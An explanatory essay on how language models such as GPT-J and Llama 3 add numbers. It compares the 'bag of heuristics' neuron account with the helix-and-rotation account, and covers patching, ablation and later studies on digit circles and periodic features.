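# Can a clean algorithm and a bag of heuristics both faithfully describe one network?

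## The question and the concepts it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. One of its regular test cases is adding small whole numbers. A language model learns to complete "18 + 4 =" with "22" while being trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, without anyone programming in a procedure for addition. The task is small and the answers are easy to check, but a network could do it in quite different ways, from rote memory to something like column addition.

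Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models and concluded that they answer with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each fire on a simple pattern in the numbers and many of them slightly boost the matching answers. The researchers found neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described an algorithm in which the network places each number on several circles and a line, and adds by rotation, much as one moves the hand of a clock.

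Both papers study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they use closely related Llama models (Llama 3 in the earlier paper, Llama 3.1 in the later one). Their tasks differed slightly. Nikankin and colleagues gave the models bare sums with numbers from 0 to 300, and GPT-J got only 23% of the additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept both numbers below 100 and put the instruction "Output ONLY a number" in front, which raised GPT-J's accuracy to 80.5%. This may explain some of the difference between the papers' conclusions, but it is hard to say how much, since both groups ran their main experiments on sums that the models had answered correctly.

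### From prompt to answer

Both groups studied transformers, the dominant design for language models. Take GPT-J and the prompt "18 + 4 =".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J has a single token for each number up to 361, so the prompt becomes four tokens: 18, +, 4 and =. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. From here on there is one such vector at each of the four positions, and the network's 28 layers change it only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. For one position and one layer,

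new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

The model takes its prediction from the last position, "=". The vector there initially contains nothing about 18 or 4, so attention heads have to move that information to it. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all, and only a few matter much for addition.

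The other half of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on one position at a time. In GPT-J it contains 16,384 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and puts the result through a nonlinear function, which yields a single number, the neuron's activation. (In Llama models the activation is a product of two weighted sums, with the nonlinear function on one of them.) Each neuron also has a fixed output vector. The layer multiplies every output vector by its neuron's activation and adds them all up:

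MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ,

where n is an activation and w an output vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, pass on a helpful way to think of this: a neuron's input weights act as a pattern detector, and its output vector is what the layer adds when the pattern turns up. The activation changes from "18 + 4 =" to "18 + 5 =". The output vector never does.

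After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the vector at "=" and a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. To do this, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives each token a score, called its logit. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. The model gives the highest probability to "22" if "22" has the highest logit.

The final vector is a sum, so each logit is also a sum, and we can calculate how much a single neuron contributes directly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and its output vector has a dot product of 0.2 with the stored vector for "22" and −0.1 with the one for "23". Then it raises the logit of 22 by 0.6 and lowers that of 23 by 0.3. This calculation leaves out a rescaling step before the final vector is compared with the stored vectors, and it leaves out the neuron's indirect effects through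 later layers.

### Neurons, directions and subspaces

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted combination of the numbers, and a subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. A plane through the origin is a subspace with two dimensions. A plane of interest need not line up with any one neuron's output vector, and dozens of neurons may each add a little to it.

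In an invented example, a plane in the residual stream contains a circle with ten evenly spaced marks for the digits 0 to 9. Each number is placed at the mark for its last digit, so 2, 12 and 22 are all at 72 degrees, which is roughly the point (0.31, 0.95). Neuron A has the output vector (1, 0) in this plane, and neuron B has (0, 1). If A's activation is 0.31 and B's is 0.95, their outputs sum to the mark for 2.

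Someone who goes neuron by neuron will record two activations, and will want to know which sums make A fire and which make B fire. Someone who looks at the plane will record one position, "last digit 2". Both have described the same event. In symbols, let R be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane. The position in the plane is then

Rᵀ(n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) = n₁Rᵀw₁ + n₂Rᵀw₂ + …

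and the two sides are equal for any network and any plane whatever. The equality on its own is cheap. It does not show that later layers make any use of the plane, or that either way of keeping the books explains anything.

The plane also holds less information. If we add a neuron C with the output vector (1, 1), activations of 0.10 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.21 for C lead to the same point. Such overlaps are unavoidable in real networks such as GPT-J, where one MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, plotted a real case in Llama-3.1-8B, for the question of what time it is four hours after 18:00. In each of several planes, the output vectors of a few neurons add up to an arrow that points to 22.

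There is a technical reason to consider neurons the more natural of these two units. If the coordinates of the residual stream were rotated and every matrix that touches it were adjusted to match, the network would behave exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status. This does not work inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful more often than arbitrary directions are.

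*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that researchers have used, and its main criticism of neurons is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Its hypothetical example is a neuron that fires for capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A subspace can isolate a quantity that the network spreads over many neurons, but it is harder to find. A researcher can check neurons one at a time, but there are infinitely many directions, so finding the right subspace usually takes a prior hypothesis, labelled data or extra training. That training adds parameters that were never part of the network.

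### Patching, ablation and circuits

A network can contain a quantity that has no effect on its output. Researchers therefore intervene on the network to find out which quantities it uses.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on one prompt and save its internal states, then run it on a second prompt and replace part of its internal state with the saved value. Nikankin and colleagues saved the states for "21 + 17 =" and inserted them, one component at a time, into a run on "226 − 68 =". A component mattered if patching it made 158 less likely and 38 more likely.

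The choice of prompts determines what such a test can detect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the network processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where it tracks the language. By the same reasoning, a swap between 21 + 17 and 226 − 68 changes both numbers and the operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark changed only one of the two numbers, which gave them a narrower test of where the network holds that number.

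They also patched in the other direction, from the run with the right answer into the altered run, and measured how far the right answer recovered. The two directions can give different results. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B supply the right input. Breaking A alone then ruins the answer, but restoring A alone in a broken run does not recover it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but breaking A alone does not ruin it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that variations in metric and method can lead to different interpretability results, so we should expect some disagreement between careful groups.

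Patching works on subspaces too. If h is the current vector and h′ the saved one, the patched vector is

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h),

which swaps the part inside the subspace and leaves everything else alone. In the invented example, one could move the position on the circle from the mark for 2 to the mark for 7. If the network takes the last digit from that plane and nowhere else, "18 + 4 =" should now come out as 27.

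Ablation removes a contribution instead of swapping it. The simplest version sets it to zero. If we do this to the whole output of an MLP layer at the "=" position, the model may well fail on "18 + 4 =", but the failure could mean either that the layer supplied the sum or only that it supplied the fact that a number comes next. Replacing the output with its average over many arithmetic prompts is less disruptive, since it should roughly preserve whatever the prompts have in common. Either method may put the network in a state that it would never reach by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe how other components sometimes compensate for part of an ablated component's effect (about 70% in one case), which makes that component look less important than it was.

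A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the performance remains. Nikankin and colleagues call the remaining share the circuit's faithfulness. Researchers also use "faithfulness" more broadly for how well any description matches what happens inside a network, but this broader sense means little unless they state the measure and the interventions.

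The two groups mostly agree on the circuit for addition. A few attention heads bring information about the two numbers to the "=" position, where middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. The groups disagree about what those MLP layers are doing.

### Three possible answers

The accounts may be rivals. If so, at most one of them is right about how GPT-J adds, and there should be some intervention for which they predict different outputs. The papers' wording encourages this reading. Nikankin and colleagues set heuristics against algorithms in their title, and Kantamneni and Tegmark present their findings as striking evidence that models learn "complex mathematical algorithms" from general text.

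The two descriptions may instead describe one process at different levels of detail, like a line of a computer program and the machine instructions that execute it. The neurons, with their simple rules, would then carry out the rotation, and the description in terms of circles would leave out which neuron did what. This holds only if a change to a number's position on the circles corresponds to some change in the network, with matching effects on the answer. The theory of causal abstraction turns that requirement into an exact test.

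Or each account may describe a different part of the computation. The network might add partly by rotation while other neurons contribute in ways unrelated to circles, or it might use one method for some sums and another for the rest. Authors on both sides allow for this. Nikankin and colleagues call earlier work that found circular number features in language models "only a partial view" of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark grant that their algorithm "could be one method of an ensemble". If so, the network should still be able to do some sums after a researcher disables only the rotation.

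## Addition described as many simple neuron rules

Nikankin and colleagues proposed the "bag of heuristics" account in October 2024. They did most of their work on Llama 3 8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Besides addition, they studied subtraction, multiplication and integer division.

### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

For each operator the group took 100 prompts that the model answered correctly and patched one component at a time, as in the earlier example with "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". If P is a probability before the patch and P* the same probability after it, a component's score averages the relative rise in the probability of 38 and the relative fall in that of 158:

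½ [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ].

In Llama 3 8B, three attention heads matter for all four operators. One copies information about the first number to the "=" position, and the other two do the same for the operator and the second number. Addition needs three more heads, and multiplication needs seventeen.

To check the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with averages. They then divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, and rescaled this ratio so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged out scores 0. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operators, with 0.97 for addition and 0.90 for multiplication. This measure is more lenient than accuracy. If the right answer has a logit of 19.8 and a wrong one has 20, the network gets the sum wrong even though the ratio before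 rescaling is 0.99.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. These succeeded only at the "=" position and only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers focused on the MLP neurons in those last 16 layers. They patched these neurons one by one and found that most had hardly any effect. When they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each layer (roughly 1.5%) and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages, faithfulness remained high. They chose a separate set of 3,200 neurons for each operator, because roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operator were unique to it.

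### What one neuron contributes

The group examined each neuron's activation and its output vector separately. For the activation, they ran the model on pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 and drew a heatmap for each neuron, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. For the output vector, they used a technique called the logit lens, which compares the vector with the model's stored vector for each token and shows which numbers it promotes most. Here are four of their examples for addition:

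| Layer and neuron | Rules that the neuron matched | Numbers it promotes most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31, 9208 | sum between 240 and 270; sum between 250 and 300; tens digit of the sum is 5 | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 |
| 31, 2919 | tens digit of the sum is 6; sum ends in 64 | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63 |
| 17, 1463 | first number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5; same for the second number | 2, 542, 792, 979, 372 |
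| 16, 10226 | first number at most 50; first number at most 100; second number at most 100 | 922, 169, 322, 258, 873 |

Nikankin and colleagues call the two neurons in layer 31 direct heuristics. Each fires on a property of the result and promotes numbers that have roughly this property. The other two neurons are indirect heuristics. They respond to one of the numbers being added, and the numbers they promote are mostly useless as answers. For example, neuron 1463 favours numbers that end in 2, which doesn't help answer 12 + 7. The researchers' explanation is that the output vectors of such neurons often carry information for later layers to use.

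Most of the rules concern a range, a remainder or a pattern of digits in either operand or the result. Less often, a neuron fires when both operands are equal or, in division only, promotes a small set of unrelated results such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons fire on other properties of the prompt and promote other sets of numbers. Since 158 belongs to many of these sets, it gets the highest logit.

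### Matching neurons to rules

The group arrived at its list of rule types by looking through heatmaps. A program then tested every important neuron against every rule.

Of the 90,601 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, 5,146 satisfy the rule "the sum is between 150 and 180". To test a neuron against this rule, the program counts how many of the 5,146 pairs on which the neuron is most active satisfy it. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplies each activation by the logit that the output vector gives to the correct answer. If at least 60% of the pairs overlap (3,088 in this case), the neuron gets the label. A neuron can have several labels.

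By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one rule. The researchers had no independent record of what the neurons do, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches different thresholds produced.

The threshold is much easier to reach for some rules than for others. About half of all pairs have an even first number, so a neuron that fired at random would overlap by about 50% with the rule "the first number is even". The same neuron would reach only about 6% on the rule for sums between 150 and 180. There are also many rules to try, since the remainder rules alone cover 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, and each can apply to the first number, the second number or the result. So the 91% is hard to interpret without comparing it to the share of unimportant neurons that pass the same test.

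### Switching the neurons off

The knockout experiments are better evidence, because they test whether a neuron's label predicts which sums the neuron matters for.

In the first experiment, Nikankin and colleagues took one rule at a time and set all the neurons labeled with it to zero. They measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfied the rule and, as a control, on 100 that did not. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on the others. The researchers give two reasons why the model still answered so many matching prompts correctly. Some neurons do not fire on all the prompts that their rule covers, and each prompt also satisfies several other rules, whose neurons were still working.

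In the second experiment, the group took each correctly answered prompt, listed the rules it satisfied, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from those whose rules the prompt did not satisfy. Switching off the matching neurons did much more damage in all four models. This is a good control because both sets came from neurons that matter for arithmetic. The labels must therefore contain information about when a neuron is needed, even if one doubts the 60% threshold.

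### Training and errors

A network might first learn one method and later replace it with another. The group checked for this using copies of Pythia that its developers had published from many points in its training. The copies examined ranged from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would keep their role until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Knocking out 25 neurons per layer that matched a given prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so it is unlikely that the model went through a period of adding without these neurons. This evidence doesn't cover the first 23,000 steps. Even after training, Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on this range of numbers, and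 the knockout tests covered only the prompts it got right.

The group also looked at why Llama 3 8B makes mistakes, comparing 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. One hypothesis was that the bag sometimes contains too few neurons that match the prompt, but the incorrectly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average. The other was that the neurons sometimes give the correct answer too little support, either because they fail to fire when they should or because their output vectors give that answer a low logit. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was lower on the incorrectly answered prompts, but only slightly.

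That is weak evidence for an explanation of the errors, because a model answers wrongly when some other number has a higher logit than the correct one, and the comparison measures only the support for the correct number. The comparison does show that counting the neurons that match a prompt is a poor way to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

### From simple rules to "no algorithm"

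Nikankin and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the paper's introduction, they suggest that models "may not be employing a single, cohesive algorithm". In the abstract, they say without qualification that models use neither robust algorithms nor memorisation. On their project page, they infer from the training experiments that a separate algorithmic mechanism is "unlikely", and they also refer to a "current lack of an arithmetic algorithm" in language models.

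The experiments support the weakest of these claims much better than the strongest. An adder in a computer chip consists of logic gates, each with a rule as simple as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". An engineer who disabled gates one group at a time would find that each group matters for some sums and not for others, yet the chip adds by a general procedure. Showing that a network has no such procedure would require evidence about how its neurons work together, but the knockouts mostly show which neurons matter and when. None of the knockouts disproves a prediction derived from a specific algorithm.

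A further problem is that each direct heuristic describes the outcome of a small piece of addition but not how the network carried it out. A neuron that fires when the sum is between 150 and 180, or when the sum is even, responds to a property of a + b, but the attention heads deliver information about a and b separately. Either the neuron combines the two or an earlier layer has already done so. If the network uses an algorithm, it would be in how a and b are combined.

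The paper calls the combination of heuristics "unordered", which also seems too strong. Indirect heuristics often work by supplying features to later layers, so at least some rules depend on others.

Column addition done correctly always gives the right answer, but these models make mistakes. Even Llama 3 8B gets 3% of additions wrong on numbers up to 300. If a "robust algorithm" means a procedure that gives the right answer every time, the error rates alone show that the models do not have one, as the group claims. But a network that carried out a general method imprecisely would also make mistakes. The failure analysis does not show whether the models use heuristics or an imprecise general method, because either could be expected to produce weak support for the correct answer.

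Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic number features exist but argue, against earlier work on Fourier features, that many other features are also involved, along with "heuristics relying on these features". Accepting periodic features is a considerable concession, because a remainder rule is periodic by definition. A neuron for "remainder 2 when divided by 5" responds to 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on. The group also found neurons in the first MLP layer that respond to single numbers in this way, including one for numbers ending in 8, and suggested that the later heuristic neurons use such patterns.

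They chose rule types that people can recognise, and they name this as a limitation because a network may divide up the task in ways nobody thought to look for. They add that models that read numbers digit by digit might give different results.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

The finding that a small set of neurons carries much of the arithmetic has held up well in Llama models. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare sums, Python code and word problems. Many of the important neurons were the same in all three formats. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions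 and subtractions, while using random neurons corrected almost none.

The rule labels were less consistent across formats. Naganna and colleagues applied the same matching procedure, with the same 60% threshold, to the shared neurons in each format. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 53.9% of these neurons got exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. The average over the four operators was 30.6%. The labels are far from arbitrary, since chance would give about 5% for addition, and the test is strict, since a neuron with several labels fails if just one of them changes. Still, one might have hoped for more agreement, because the types are broad ("remainder of the result" is one type, whatever the divisor) and a rule about numbers should apply in any format.

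In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn a hierarchy of shortcuts for multiplication, starting with the simplest, and do not learn the algorithm. This is similar to Nikankin and colleagues' conclusion. Other researchers have also described OthelloGPT, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game, as a bag of heuristics.

The main revision groups the neurons by digit position. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, searched for neurons whose activations depend on one digit position, for example on the 7 + 1 in 347 + 231. They copied the activations of the units group from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. If the group handles only the units, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens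 and 68.5% for the hundreds.

About 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these groups, so each swap was a large intervention. The result also differs slightly from column addition. When the copied units digit came from a sum with a carry, the model usually produced the new digit without carrying the 1, which suggests that it handles carries somewhere else.

Baeumel and colleagues then looked at the most digit-sensitive neurons and found rules like those from 2024, grouped by digit position. A neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They propose that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit-by-digit circuits rather than an alternative to them, though they call this check small and qualitative. They also cite Lindsey and colleagues, who describe one pathway in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the rough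 size of a result and another for its last digit. Feucht and colleagues found a different grouping in Llama 3.1 8B, by the period of a circle instead of digit position.

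## Addition described as rotation on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how a network represents a single number and examined its neurons last. They ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and took the residual stream after the first layer. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves of different lengths, and found strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They also found evidence that the network represents magnitude, because a vector's position along the direction in which the vectors for 0 to 99 differ most changes roughly linearly with the number.

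That line has a sharp break at 100, so GPT-J probably represents three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a reason to study only numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues use a wider range, in which about 11% of the pairs have both numbers below 100.

### One line and four circles

The proposal is that the vector for a number a is approximately

helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ, where

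B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

B(a) has nine entries: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods. The matrix C, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fit to the data, assigns each entry a direction in the residual stream. An ordinary helix, shaped like a spring, combines one circle with one line. Here four circles share a line, so the researchers call the shape a generalised helix. They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the Fourier transform. The period of 100 is partly an assumption, since many slow waves were strong and the researchers chose that one because people write numbers in base 10.

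On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 18 is one full turn plus eight steps, which puts it at 288 degrees, or roughly the point (0.31, −0.95). Here are both numbers from "18 + 4 =" on all four circles:

| Period | Turn per unit | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Sum of the angles, without full turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
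| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 36° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 100 | 3.6° | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° |

The last column exactly matches the position of 22 on each circle. So one can add 4 to 18 by starting at 18 on every circle and rotating by that circle's angle for 4.

The circle with period 100 gives each number below 100 its own place, but neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, an explainer from an interpretability company, gives the example of 17, which is very close to 16 and 18 on that circle but opposite them on the circle with period 2. The line is also needed because all four periods divide 100, so 22 and 122 have the same position on every circle.

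Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997) and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time. They conjecture that the network uses circles rather than just the line because circles protect it against small errors in its own representations.

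### Putting the helix in place of the real vector

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on an altered sum, a′ + b, and replaced the vector at the first number with helix(a). They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer to a + b, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they inserted the real vector, the circles without the line, and a polynomial in a. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most and assumes nothing about circles. The table gives the effect at the best layer for each method, on addition and five other tasks:

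| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

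For addition, nine entries recover 86% of the full vector's effect, and the circles alone recover 82%. The controls are good. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no effect, so the formula cannot fit just any data. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers beat PCA on the remaining 20%. Removing the helix's subspace from the stream hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

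The helix does worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. I find the last the most informative, because the model only has to repeat the number it was given, and the helix still loses about a third of the effect. GPT-J's number vectors must contain something useful that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that there may be additional structure, but are confident that GPT-J uses the helix for addition.

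### Four stages in GPT-J

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J computes a + b by first placing each number on a helix at that number's position in the prompt. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then move both helices to the "=" position. There, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, with help from a few heads. MLP layers 19 to 27 and some late heads then turn that helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after a method other researchers had described in small networks trained only on modular addition.

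The evidence for the second stage comes from patching attention heads. Patching just 20 of the 448 heads produces 84% of the effect of patching them all. The researchers sorted these 20 into eleven that carry the helices for a and b, five that write the helix for a + b to the logits, and four that do some of both. When they restricted each head to its category's role, the 20 heads together kept almost 80% of their effect.

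"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" measures how much of each MLP layer's effect remains when helix(a+b) replaces the layer's output, and how much of the effect goes directly to the logits without passing through later layers. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix fit improves and most of the effect is indirect. At layer 19, the fit gets worse and more of the effect becomes direct. This is what one would expect if the earlier layers build the helix and the later ones read it out. At some layers, helix(a+b) also reproduces the state at "=" better than a PCA with 27 dimensions.

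### Periodic neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark then estimated the influence of every MLP neuron. When they kept the 4,587 most influential neurons, about 1%, and set the rest to their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. Nikankin and colleagues had kept a similarly small share of neurons in Llama 3 8B.

Instead of matching each neuron to a rule, they fitted a formula to its preactivation, the weighted sum that the neuron computes before applying its nonlinear function:

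N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ],

where t runs over a, b and a+b, and T over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. This gives each neuron 27 constants to describe its behaviour on 10,000 sums. With the fitted values in place of the real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance that these neurons provide. In layers 14 to 18, the terms in a and b dominate the fits. From layer 19, the terms in a+b do.

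Most of the important neurons are therefore approximately periodic, and the remaining quarter of the performance depends on something the formula does not capture. The neurons' output is less regular than their input. Influential late neurons raise and lower the logits of possible answers in a repeating pattern, often with the same period as their input, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not model these patterns well with simple trigonometric functions.

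The periods help explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it answers with a wrong number, that number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the most likely wrong answers are at the neighbouring peaks. The logits also slope downward overall, which favours the lower peak. This explains the errors better than a failure to carry, since errors of −10 were no more common on sums that require a carry. The failure analysis by Nikankin and colleagues did not predict which wrong number a model would give.

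### The missing step

The residual stream adds vectors, and adding vectors does not add angles. On the circle with period 10, the points for 18 and 4 are (0.31, −0.95) and (−0.81, 0.59). Their sum is (−0.50, −0.36), which points to 216 degrees, the mark for 6. The right answer is the mark for 2, at 72 degrees. Getting there takes multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

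The first line gives 0.31 × (−0.81) − (−0.95) × 0.59 = 0.31, which is the cosine of 72 degrees. MLP neurons could supply such products, because a nonlinear function of a sum generally contains them (for example, squaring x + y produces 2xy). Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses identities like these, but they could not isolate the computation. They also note that an alternative method, called Pizza, exists even in very small networks, so a network has more than one way to combine two positions on a circle into a third.

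This gap is large because the missing step is the addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that constructing the a+b helix is the crux of the Clock algorithm, so finding this helix in all three models is compelling evidence for the algorithm. I think they conclude this too quickly. A reader can't tell from a sum written in decimal digits whether the writer used column addition or looked it up in a table. Likewise, many heuristic neurons together could push the state at "=" towards the right place on each circle, and the result would pass the same patching test.

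There is much better evidence for how the model represents numbers than for how it adds them. In GPT-J, for numbers below 100, the operands reach the middle layers largely as positions on circles, and the sum leaves those layers in the same form. Any account of how the model adds has to fit both facts. Feucht and colleagues have since partly explained the addition step in Llama 3.1 8B, where they identified 28 neurons in one layer that compute the sum separately for each period.

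The original paper's evidence for rotation was weakest in Llama. The helix for a single number works well in that model, but the helix for a+b matters less than in the other two models. In a post accompanying the paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark call the a+b helix a "considerably worse fit" to the state at "=". They suggest that Llama's different MLP design favours other methods. This makes rotation hard to compare with the bag of heuristics, since the most detailed evidence for heuristics comes from Llama 3 8B and that for rotation comes from GPT-J.

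### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed a different set of circles, one for each digit position, each with ten marks. They also started from errors. When Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit.

Probes, simple maps from the residual stream to a position on a circle, were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. They got every base-10 digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In base 5 the figures were 67% and 72%, and no other base reached 20%. Using a single circle for the whole number gave the right answer less than 1% of the time.

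Their causal evidence is weaker. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit. In about half of all cases, the answer was at least close, such as when the digit changed but was off by one. The same kind of edit along a line instead of a circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

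The units circle is the same as the helix's period-10 circle. The tens circle places 10 to 19 all at 36 degrees and jumps to 72 degrees at 20, whereas the helix's period-100 circle advances by 3.6 degrees with every number. These two may be hard to distinguish with probes. Rotating the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees puts every number below 100 closest to the tens circle's position for its own tens digit. So a successful probe for the tens digit does not show that the network stores that digit separately.

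The distinction matters for the algorithm because digit circles need a carry and the smooth circle does not. For 18 + 4, the units circle goes from 8 to 2, and something must then advance the tens circle by one. On the smooth circle, adding the angles for 18 and 4 (64.8° + 14.4° = 79.2°) gives the angle for 22 directly. The digit-specific neurons that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 fit digit circles better, but the lack of a link between carries and GPT-J's errors fits the smooth circle slightly better. A model could also have both. Levy and Geva say their results do not rule out several redundant representations.

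### How common the circles are

Periodic number representations turn up almost everywhere, so finding them in a network is not very significant. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including older word embeddings that don't use a transformer. The peaks even appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

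The researchers therefore used a stricter test, which was whether a linear classifier could predict a number's remainder from its vector. They trained several kinds of network, each with roughly 300 million parameters, on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 for remainders after division by 10. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored close to 0 even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

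They also proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading off the remainder. A peak means only that the average vector for numbers ending in 2, for example, differs from the average for numbers ending in 3. If the vectors within each group are spread widely enough, the groups overlap and no linear classifier can separate them.

This undermines the first step in Kantamneni and Tegmark's argument, the Fourier transform, much more than the later ones, because their patching experiments do not rely on the peaks. Large pretrained models also pass the stricter test, since Fu and colleagues could read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

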